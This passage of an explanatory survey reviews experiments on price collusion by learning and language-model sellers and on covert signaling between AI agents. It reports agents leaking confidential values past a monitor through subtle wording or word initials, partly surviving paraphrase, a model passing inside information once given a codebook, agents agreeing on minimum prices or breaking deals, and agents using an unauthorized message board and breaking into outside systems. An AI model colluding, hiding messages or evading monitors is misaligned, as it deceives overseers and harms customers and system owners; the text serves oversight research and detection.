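The forced cuts are strong evidence that these sellers had learned to punish, but they show less about why. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, at least one seller was not quite playing its best response, although the average loss from this was tiny. A learned threat and incomplete exploration can both be present in the same market, and their proportions might differ with another algorithm.

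### High prices with no threat at all

Prices can also stay high when neither seller threatens the other and both do well. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive. Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues studied a market in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. A second seller looks for the most profitable way to price against it. They proved that prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller must draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, which cannot react to anything and so cannot carry a threat.

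A small example shows how this can happen. In each round, one customer will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller, and the product costs nothing to make. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. Suppose the second seller draws its prices at random so that the chance of a price of at least x is 3.68/x, for any x between $3.68 and $10. If the first seller charges any x in this range, it makes the sale with probability 3.68/x and so earns $3.68 on average. A very slight change to the second seller's probabilities is enough to make a price just under $10 the first seller's best choice, so a no-regret learner will end up charging that price. The second seller then undercuts it in 63% of rounds and also earns about $3.68 per round. The customer pays $7.36 on average.

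The second seller draws its prices at random, independently of anything it knows, so they reveal nothing about what it knows. It also doesn't respond to the first seller, which has adapted to the overall distribution of those prices. If an overseer forced the first seller to cut its price, the overseer would see no punishment from the second, yet customers would still be paying far more than under competition.

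### Language models in the same market

Q-learning sellers learn slowly. At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 590 days at one a minute. Language models are already trained, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in essentially the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw all recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself written plans and insights for the next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program. Prices were the only channel between the agents.

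Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. They later found that the results also held with GPT-5.2.

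Fish and colleagues then looked at the agents' written plans. Of roughly 88,000 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such plans affected prices, they restarted the recorded runs at an early round, erased one agent's notes and gave it a plan that warned against a price war. They did this with three warnings, for each agent in all 42 runs and at 12 different rounds, for a total of 3,024 combinations. Agents with the implanted warning set substantially higher prices.

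This comes closer to a channel than anything in the Q-learning markets. A plan is private, and implanting one changed the agent's price. In the recorded runs, agents also tended to lower or raise their prices after a rival did the same, an effect that faded over several rounds. A rival could therefore have been responding, through the price, to a plan it had never seen. But the evidence for that response is a correlation, and two copies of the same model reading the same price history may well move together anyway. Fish and colleagues did not measure how much of a plan could be read from a price. An experimenter could complete the test by following the rival for several rounds after each implant. The evidence so far supports adaptation, and prices may also have revealed some of the agents' private intentions.

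### Four models, four habits

Lee used a version of this market with four sellers and models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. All were the cheapest on offer and ran with as little reasoning as possible. The sellers had equal costs and could not send each other messages. Lee tried 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured results over the last 50 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

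| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers had the highest average price in this table and the lowest profits. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. Their notes almost never mentioned cooperation or collusion, and mostly stated a rule about staying near the other prices. A regulator who looked only at prices would suspect these sellers first, although of the four single-model groups they show the least evidence of profitable coordination.

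Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the market also settled at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The sellers had exchanged no information before setting their first prices, so their identical openings came from a shared habit, like the matching answers of isolated language models in the previous section. Because the opening price was always 3.00, it also carried no information within an all-Gemini market.

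In a mixed market, a firm's opening price can reveal which model it uses, a fact that is otherwise private. Every Claude seller opened at 2.50, so a rival that knew the models' pricing habits could tell a Claude seller from a Gemini seller after one round. There is no sign that the agents used this information, and their instructions did not mention that the other firms were using language models.

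High prices also persisted with very little punishment in Lee's markets. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later they did so only 22% and 18% of the time. Those rates were still above their ordinary rates of price changes, 8% and 3% of rounds, so the sellers had not stopped reacting altogether. But a rival could usually undercut them without prompting a price cut. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged an average of 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and had a profit gain of 0.87 against 0.59.

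Lee compares this with price leadership, in which one firm keeps its price high and the others profit by staying just below it. The comparison fits the profits well, but it doesn't show that Gemini was trying to get its rivals to follow, as BP arguably was in Perth. Gemini opened at 3.00 whoever its rivals were and before it had seen anything from them, so the simpler reading is that it habitually opened high and the others adapted. The effects of mixing models are also uncertain. Gemini's presence seemed to raise profits in the DeepSeek markets, but none of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

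### When sellers can also talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested sellers with and without a way to message each other. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded for 30 rounds. A unit was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In every round, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In one set of 10 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

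With messages, the sellers asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices grew more alike. Without messages, their asking prices did not stay above the competitive level after the first 10 rounds, although their written reasoning still showed some interest in cooperating. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Despite their higher asking prices, the sellers with messages made less total profit, $451 against $613, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

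The sellers here clearly passed information to each other, but they did so through messages. Agrawal and colleagues also added an overseer program that could limit the sellers to five characters per message if it found them colluding. Some sellers then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, which another seller could read as a suggestion to lower prices. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, later used the same market to compare how a partner and an outsider react to a message.

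Agrawal and colleagues describe one way of signaling through the price itself. When trading has stalled, a seller can lower its asking price by one cent to show that it would like to cooperate. This costs almost nothing, like US West's last three digits, but unlike them it also has an ordinary use, because the auction serves the lowest asking price first and a single cent can put a seller at the front of the queue. In half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, strings of one-cent undercuts took the price down to near the competitive level. An overseer would have to see how the other sellers respond to tell whether a one-cent cut is an offer to cooperate or the next step in a price war. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether other sellers took it as an offer.

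Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison between sellers with and without a private back-channel. Three to eight agents set prices, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had the back-channel, one agent pointed out in round 1 that everyone's wholesale cost was 10 and that a price war would hurt them all, and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct line of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

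Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. That is plainly right for the agents with a back-channel, but less clear for those without one, because Anthropic does not report the prices or the number of runs. Sellers with equal costs also charge the same price under perfect competition, at a level close to cost. If the matched price was well above 10, the agents may have been following each other on the board, or they may have arrived at the same number separately. The second explanation is plausible because in another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of a software project exactly the same name. Agents this similar could set identical prices without learning anything from each other. Anthropic could check by asking copies that cannot see the board to set a price.

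A message about prices can also be a poor predictor of later prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The email would have misled any rival that took it as a statement of the model's plans, so the posted price was better evidence.

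### Prices without channels, channels without high prices

None of these experiments gave a seller private information about the market that changed from round to round, such as a cost that only it could see. A price could therefore reveal only the seller's own plans and habits, which only Fish and colleagues manipulated. An experimenter could easily add such information by flipping a coin before each round to set one seller's cost at 1.0 or 1.2. If that seller's price changed with its cost, and its rival's next price changed in response, information would have passed between them. But this might be only the ordinary cue that any competitor's price provides.

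A high price alone therefore does not show that a channel exists, and looking for high prices is a poor way to find one. The bidders who wrote market numbers into their bids in the FCC auction had a working code, and it lowered the prices they paid. Agrawal and colleagues' sellers could write to each other in plain English, but their average trade was only 52 cents above the competitive price, well within the margin of error.

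## Signals in messages between language models

Unlike the pricing experiments, studies of messages between language models usually give the sender a secret that changes from round to round, so researchers can directly measure how much of it the receiver recovers. A sender also has far more choice in wording a message than in setting a price. A short report can be summarized accurately in thousands of different sentences, and a sender that chooses among them based on private information may convey that information to a receiver without writing anything suspicious. Hiding information in innocent-looking text is usually called steganography.

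### Codes on request, codes for a reward

Early research tested whether models could hide messages if somebody wanted them to. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) broke this ability into parts in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* and tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One part is settling on the same code without discussing it. Two separate copies of GPT-4 did this about 56% of the time with simple encoding schemes, but only about 16% of the time with complex ones. Another part is applying a code accurately. GPT-4 did this 92% of the time with a standard format for writing data as text and 54% of the time with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It could not carry out modern encryption by itself.

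Motwani and colleagues also had models pass hidden messages in front of an overseer program, and about 26% of the time, GPT-4 agents coordinated without alerting it. They concluded that models at the time lacked the abilities needed for advanced steganography, although those abilities had improved sharply with GPT-4. They also concluded that monitoring, together with ordinary security measures, would probably contain the risk.

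In one of their case studies, GPT-4 had inside information about companies, instructions not to share it, and a warning that an overseer was reading its output. It refused to give a user advice based on that information, but passed the information on once the user supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a codebook and that the overseer supposedly lacked. Because the user had to supply this knowledge, the case is still close to signaling on request.

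Motwani and colleagues also explained why agents might start hiding messages without being asked to. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its points for achieving its main goal and its points for following the rules. If collusion raises the first, and only detected collusion lowers the second, then secret collusion scores best, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. For example, if honest work earns 10 points, collusion adds 3 and detection subtracts 5, then honest agents earn 10, open colluders 8 and secret colluders 13.

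Mathew and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Hidden in Plain Text*. Dineen and colleagues describe two methods that the team used to produce collusion. The first trained the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The second left the acting agents' weights unchanged and used separate learner models, which read batches of labeled results and rewrote the agents' instructions accordingly. The collusion emerged as a means of earning the reward, and some of the hidden schemes survived paraphrasing when they had been optimized against it. This is much closer to emergence than GPT-4 with a codebook, but the improvements came from an outside learner with access to labeled results, and two agents simply working together would not have such a learner.

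### Four sentences and one bit

Dineen and colleagues removed that outside help in their experiments with frontier models. In each round, the sender saw a confidential value from 0 to 3 and four sentences summarizing the same public inspection report. All four said, in different words, that nothing further needed doing, so none literally disclosed the value. The sender picked a sentence and the receiver guessed the value. Both then learned only whether the guess was right. The receiver never saw the true value, even after a mistake, and the sender never saw the guess. The order of the sentences changed every round, so their position could not serve as a code.

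The models' weights stayed fixed, so each agent could learn only from a written record of its own earlier rounds. The sender had instructions to maximize the team's score and not to disclose the value to the receiver. The instructions did not explain how scoring worked, but the team scored only when the receiver got the value right, so the instruction not to disclose it conflicted with the instruction to maximize the score.

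This is Lewis's signaling game with four states. Four values and four sentences allow 24 one-to-one codes. Telling 24 equally likely codes apart takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, so a receiver that gets at most 1 bit per round needs at least about five rounds on average. Dineen and colleagues calculated how quickly a receiver would learn if the sender kept to one code from the start. Their receiver tracks every code that fits the results so far and makes the guess that the largest number of them support. Its expected accuracy rises from 25% to 71% after four rounds and 97% after eight.

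Real pairs had a harder task, because no code existed at the start and neither agent knew of one. Dineen and colleagues ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models, then tested each pair without letting it learn any further. Six of the nine pairings scored above the 25% expected from guessing. The pairing with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles scored 95%. When Claude Sonnet 5 sent and Sol received, the pair did well above chance, but with the roles reversed, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

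In another set of 20 games, Sol pairs had reached 54% after eight rounds, well short of the careful receiver's 97%. Dineen and colleagues then continued each game in two versions, one with feedback and one without. The pairs that still received feedback reached 87.5% by round 24, while those without it stayed at about 58%. Further practice therefore added little without feedback.

They also found that information appeared in the messages before the receiver could use it. After the games ended, they worked out which value each sentence had come to represent and used that key to decode messages from round four. The key was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, positive signaling appeared before positive listening. An overseer who judged the secret safe because the receiver was still guessing badly could miss information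 already in the messages.

Several controls tested what the receivers relied on. In 20 matched Sol games, pairs that kept both histories reached 94.7%. Erasing the receiver's history throughout lowered this to 24.7%, and the receiver guessed 0 on all but one of 320 checks. Erasing only the sender's history lowered it to 38.8%. Even without its history, the sender nearly always chose the same sentence for the value 0, so the receiver could still learn that pairing.

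In games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, Dineen and colleagues replaced the chosen sentence with one that Sonnet had used for a different value. When this changed the wording, the receiver guessed the replacement's value 74% of the time and the true value 8%. When they replaced the feedback with scores drawn at random from earlier rounds, accuracy fell from 53% to 24%. A receiver given the history of another game got 33% right, so most of what receivers learned applied only to their own partners.

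Some pairs of agents can coordinate with almost no learning, and the agreement that isolated copies of Sol showed on the weather sentences extends to much larger sets. In four games, two Sol agents with no shared history had to match 64 values with 64 sentences that differed only in a nonsense tag. Before any feedback, they succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. They likely agreed by using alphabetical order. A code like this would be hard to hide, because an overseer could ask a third copy of the model to read it. These agents also had permission to signal and knew that they should coordinate. Shared expectations probably helped little with the inspection sentences in the main experiment, since fresh receivers scored 25% even against the code that separate senders and receivers had jointly favored.

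### Writing past a monitor

Choosing among four supplied sentences is an artificial task, and no monitor screened the sentences. In a second experiment, the sender wrote its own messages. It worked for a security company that knew which of four network connections was malicious. The receiver worked for a customer and had to choose one connection to block. The sender had to summarize a fixed public report, which said only that logs were available, a team was investigating and updates would follow. Its instructions said that the identity of the malicious connection was confidential and told it not to tell the customer. Again, the sender and receiver scored only if the receiver blocked the right connection.

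Every summary had to be a single sentence of 12 to 20 words without digits or certain forbidden words. It then went to a monitor, another copy of Sol, which was told to block anything that disclosed or encoded confidential information or went beyond the public report. The monitor saw the report and the current summary, but not the finding or any earlier exchange. The sender learned more than one bit per round here, because it also saw which connection the receiver had blocked. The receiver still learned only whether it had been right.

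Dineen and colleagues ran ten games of 60 rounds for each of five senders, always with Sol as the receiver, and followed each game with 16 test decisions. The table gives the average results. In the column for the standard reply, the receiver got the same fixed sentence whatever the finding was. In the next column, it got the sender's original update but had no record of their earlier rounds.

| Sender | Correct with the original update | Correct with the standard reply | Correct without history | Updates delivered |
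|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

Sol and Terra formed a channel in all ten of their games. In the Sol games, the monitor approved every final update. Replacing an update with one written for a different finding changed the receiver's decision to match that finding in all 160 decisions tested. Together with the other two controls, this is very clear evidence of a signal. The wording changed what the receiver did, but only for a receiver that had learned from this particular sender.

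The differences in wording could be tiny. In the first Sol game, every update for one finding contained the phrase "the investigation team remains assigned", while every update for another contained "the assigned team continues investigating". The receiver identified all 16 final findings in that game when it had its history and 6 when it did not.

The other senders failed in different ways. The monitor let nearly all of Luna's updates through, but the receiver could not learn anything from them. Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor blocked most of its final updates, and blocked updates counted as failures. Opus communicated the finding in three of ten games. In one of them, it encoded the finding in the initials of adjectives, and the receiver could identify 13 of 16 findings without any history. That looks more like an ordinary code that the monitor missed than a private understanding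 between two agents.

Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. The results for OpenAI's three models fit this, but the other results in the table are harder to interpret. Sonnet failed mainly because its messages were blocked, which could reflect clumsy wording, a different approach to the instructions or the way this particular monitor judges messages.

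The monitor also made mistakes with Sol and Terra. Dineen and colleagues reviewed those senders' 320 final updates and found four in which the initials of the opening words spelled the name of a connection. Dozens of others contained claims that the report did not support, such as that the logs were already under review. The secret got through even without these lapses. Among the 228 updates with neither problem, the receiver identified 220 findings with its history and only 63 without it. A stricter monitor of the same kind would therefore have stopped some updates but left the channel working.

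It is less clear how often such channels would form in other settings. A pair passed the test for a channel if its accuracy was at least 75% and fell by at least 30 points under each control. In an earlier version of the free-writing experiment, which also told the sender to keep the value confidential, only 2 of 20 Sol pairs passed. When the instructions expressly allowed the sender to let the value influence its wording, all seven pairs passed. The two versions also differed in the public report, the monitor and the sender's feedback, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Either way, the success of all ten later Sol games is not a general rate for pairs of agents with a secret.

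The results also do not establish what the sender intended. A sender that repeated whatever wording had last gone with a correct answer, much as the urn learners did, would leave a similar record. This hardly matters to an overseer, because the secret gets out either way. It matters more that the score depended on the secret. The experiments show what agents can learn when a reward conflicts with a confidentiality rule, but they provide no evidence that agents would pass on secrets that do not improve their score.

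The channel was covert for this monitor because the monitor read each message in isolation. A monitor with the receiver's log could probably learn to read the updates too, since the receiver never saw a finding directly and learned the code only from past messages, its own choices and whether those choices had succeeded. The last eight rounds were enough for the receiver to answer 95.6% of the final checks correctly. In the games where Sonnet chose among four sentences, a simple program that matched each sentence with the guess most often confirmed as correct reached 61%, compared with 65% for the receiver. Dineen and colleagues ran the security games only with a monitor that had no memory.

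### Rewriting the messages

Paraphrasing messages is an obvious defense if their wording carries the secret. Dineen and colleagues had another copy of Sol paraphrase the final updates from the ten Sol games. This copy had access only to the public report and the message, while the receiver kept its history. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of the ten games. Paraphrasing therefore disrupted an existing channel, but accuracy remained well above chance.

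The result was different in three new games where the agents learned while the paraphraser rewrote every update, starting with the first exchange. The sender remembered its own wording, and the receiver saw only the rewritten version. After 20 rounds, these pairs were less accurate than matched pairs without paraphrasing. By round 60, their accuracy had reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while all three matched pairs had reached 100%. A defense tested only on agents that learned without it may therefore seem more effective than it is.

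Paraphrasing can also fail by changing the facts. In 45 of the 160 rewrites of established messages, the paraphraser changed the status of logs from available or awaiting review to under active review. It made 74 such changes in the games with continuous rewriting. A receiver might then be relying on differences in content that an accurate paraphraser would have removed.

Dineen and colleagues therefore looked separately at rewrites that kept to the report and preserved the original facts. Only 28 rewrites of the established messages qualified. The receiver had identified the finding from all 28 originals, but it did so from only 12 of the rewrites. Of the 48 final checks with continuous rewriting, only ten qualified. The receiver got nine of these right, compared with two without its history, but it also got six right when it saw the standard reply, which carried no information about the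 finding. Ten checks with such a high baseline are too few to show that agents can learn to signal through a faithful paraphraser. The evidence that they learned to signal through this particular paraphraser is stronger.

### Proposals for a secret language

Some widely reported cases look like emergent signaling but fit the definition only in part, or not at all. Soon after Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026, there were reports that its members were inventing a language to keep humans out. Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that a researcher traced two of the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication to human accounts that were marketing messaging apps. The third screenshot showed a post that did not exist.

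People also influenced much of the forum's other activity. Agents there normally wake on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used posting times to classify 54.8% of agents with at least five posts as human-influenced and 15.3% as autonomous. None of the six viral phenomena in the study began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, but it is a good reason not to assume that a striking post was the agent's own idea.

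*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) gives a more substantial example. One agent criticized English as wordy and ambiguous and proposed a compressed notation for machines. Other agents worked out how to read it and suggested improvements and further uses. The paper treats this as a language evolving spontaneously. But the notation would be a signaling channel only if agents used it to tell each other things they privately knew and acted on what they read. A few replies discussing the notation do not show this. The agents also discussed it in public, so it was hardly covert.

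*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides some indirect evidence against wide adoption of private codes. It compared the content of Moltbook posts over time and found that agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, a pattern it calls "interaction without influence". Its measures track general changes in wording and topic, so they could easily miss a small group with its own code.

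Kahn argues that agents on Moltbook were probably imitating science fiction and human requests for private chats. He adds that their weights were fixed, so they were not learning from what they did. Imitation is plausible, but the argument from fixed weights is weak, because Sol's weights were also fixed and it learned from its written history. A better reason to doubt that the agents were developing a private code is that Moltbook gave them no shared score that such a code would improve.

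A 2017 experiment that Kahn recalls did have such a reward. Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls without rewarding them for keeping to English. The chatbots drifted into a repetitive shorthand that looked like gibberish, but they used it to tell each other who would get what. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, though newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the chatbots down in alarm. The shorthand is a much better example of a signal than a call for a secret language, since the bots used it to make deals.

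### Traits passed on in training data

Information can also pass from one model to another without the receiving model reading it as a message. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and punctuation in the right format, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

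More harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in other ways, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A judge model rated almost 10% of answers from a student trained on the remaining output as misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Training a student on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems also produced misaligned answers, at a slightly lower rate.

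The effect, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning, depends on how closely the two models are related. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, influenced each other, but mismatched models did not do so reliably. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step by the student toward imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, will almost always move the student toward what the teacher learned and never away from it. The theorem does not give the size of this change.

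Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it less consistent in open-weight models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of the training service on which the effect appears most reliably.

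Even if the effect is general, it fits the definition of signaling poorly. The numbers depend on a private property of the teacher and change the student's later behavior. But positive listening assumes a fixed policy that selects actions in response to messages, whereas here training on the numbers changes the policy itself. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, the preference did not transfer. There is also no sign that the student's reaction shaped the teacher's output, so in biologists' terms the numbers are at most a cue.

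The controls that exposed Sol's channel, such as swapping a message and watching the receiver's next decision, would not detect anything in these numbers, because a model that reads them without being trained on them does not react. An overseer worried about inherited traits has to know which model produced the training data and test the student after training.

### An unauthorized message board

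According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately during training and testing in mid-2026 turned a shared software service into a message board. They used it to exchange discoveries and coordinate their work, and some went on to break into outside systems. OpenAI had not set up the board or told the agents to use it, and it believes the habit began as a carryover from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.

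The board was a signaling channel, since agents waited, acted and changed plans because of what others had posted. It was also emergent. But the posts that OpenAI quotes are mostly abbreviated English, and their meaning did not depend on a private code. The channel was unauthorized because of its location. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the people who handled the first security response in July did not learn of its significance. In the terms used for Lewis's game, the channel was more unnoticed than covert. The same seems true of a similar case that Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, where agents left some 18,000 posts on a public German wiki. A monitor that could decode all of Sol's incident updates would have missed both boards unless somebody had pointed it at the right server.

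## Statistical dependence as evidence of a channel

An overseer with the right logs can start by looking for patterns in them, without rerunning the agents or examining their internals. The messages alone may reveal very little. Denamganaï ran 50 simulated markets, and in 20 of them the first letter of one seller's message signaled to another seller whether to hold or lower its price. A language model that read only the first seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets for collusion. Another model, which read every seller's messages, wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion. If the logs also record the agents' actions, the overseer can run a better test by checking whether messages and actions vary together.

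### Speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination

Jaques and colleagues, who found the standing-still code in Cleanup, used two measures of this kind. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sent m and then did a. Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, except that a is the other agent's next action.

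Speaker consistency measures only how much a message reveals about the sender's next action. A seller could truthfully report its private cost in every message and still score zero if its price did not depend on that cost. An agent that always takes the same action also scores zero, whatever it writes. A high score is not evidence that the messages influence other agents.

Instantaneous coordination comes closer to measuring positive listening, but it averages over all rounds, so opposite reactions can cancel out. Suppose a sender announces "left" or "right" equally often. The receiver earns more by going the same way in half the rounds and the opposite way in the other half, and it always chooses correctly. After either message, it therefore goes left half the time. Instantaneous coordination is zero, although the message affects every move. If the overseer calculates the measure separately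 for each type of round, it is one bit. Lowe and colleagues describe a similar failure in games with random payoffs, where the receiver's best reply to a message changes from round to round.

### Messages that nobody needed

Lowe and colleagues also tested speaker consistency in games simple enough to check every step. Two agents each had 2, 4 or 8 actions, and 4, 6 or 10 message symbols they could send without penalty. In each round, both agents saw a table of payoffs for both players. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied, and then both acted at once. Their interests only partly overlapped. The agents learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a choice more likely after it brings a high reward.

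When the payoffs never changed, no communication developed, and each agent usually settled on one action. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the other player harder to predict. Speaker consistency in the 2 × 2 games rose to 0.202 nats (0.29 bits), compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen messages. In one pair they examined, an agent was clearly announcing its next move.

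They then trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent still sent symbols, but its partner received random ones instead, so the symbols an agent sent could not affect the game. Speaker consistency hardly changed. The table gives the results in nats.

| Training setup | 2 × 2 games | 4 × 4 games | 8 × 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
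| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows suggest the cause. In the normal setup, each agent was a single network with one output for messages and another for actions, and both outputs used the same final hidden layer. To act well, the network has to separate situations that call for action 1 from those that call for action 2 in that layer. The message output then tends to produce different symbols for the two groups, even if its weights are random. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, the effect nearly vanished in the smallest and largest games, but about a quarter of it remained in the 4 × 4 games.

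Lowe and colleagues also changed the messages between normally trained agents and measured the effect on the receiver's action probabilities. The change made almost no difference in 89.3% of 2 × 2 games, 97.9% of 4 × 4 games and 99.9% of 8 × 8 games. Receivers may have listened a little in the remaining 2 × 2 games, but they had little to gain from it because the payoff table already showed what the other player was likely to do. Classifiers that Lowe and colleagues trained to predict an agent's action did about as well without its message as with it.

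The result held when the agents remembered the last five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect that it could recur wherever messages and actions share layers, though they do not claim that it is common. Language models are an obvious candidate, since the same network writes an agent's messages and chooses its actions. Some dependence between the two is therefore expected, whether or not a partner reads the messages.

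### Dependence from short logs

The dependence in those games was at least real. A short log can show dependence where none exists. The overseer doesn't know the true probabilities and has to use observed frequencies, which are uneven by chance, and mutual information counts the unevenness as dependence. Since the estimate cannot fall below zero, the errors do not cancel out. For two independent variables with k and l equally likely values, N observations give an average estimate of roughly

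(k − 1)(l − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

If two sellers each pick one of 10 prices at random and the log covers 200 rounds, the formula gives 81 / (2 × 200 × ln 2), or about 0.29 bits. The true average is nearer 0.34 bits, because the approximation is poor when 200 rounds are spread over 100 possible pairs of prices. Two sellers with no connection therefore appear to share as much information as the messages and actions in the 2 × 2 games. Lowe and colleagues avoided this problem in those games by testing each trained pair on 1,000 games with only eight combinations of message and action, for which the formula gives 0.002 bits.

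With 2,000 rounds, the sellers' spurious 0.29 bits would shrink to 0.03. The overseer could also sort prices into just "high" and "low", which would bring the figure down to 0.004 bits even with 200 rounds. But coarse sorting discards fine detail, such as the market numbers US West put in the last three digits of its bids. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, sorted agents' guesses into two bins to reduce spurious dependence. He also added half an observation to every combination, so that combinations missing from a short log would not count as impossible.

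### Shuffling the log

A permutation test accounts for the bias without a formula. The overseer calculates a measure such as instantaneous coordination for the real log, then shuffles the receiver's actions among the rounds and calculates it again. Each shuffled log has the same length and the same mix of messages and actions, so it has the same bias, but the shuffling removes any link between message and action. If the real log scores higher than all 2,000 shuffled logs, the p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, which is the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can give, however strong the link is.

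The shuffle must break the suspected link and leave everything else unchanged. Prices usually drift, so this week's price resembles last week's. If two sellers' prices drift upward for unrelated reasons, the two series will match far better in the real log than in one with the weeks in random order. Sliding one seller's whole series by several weeks is safer, since it keeps the drift and breaks only the alignment between the sellers. Riedl used such time shifts, along with shuffles that mixed up the agents' identities.

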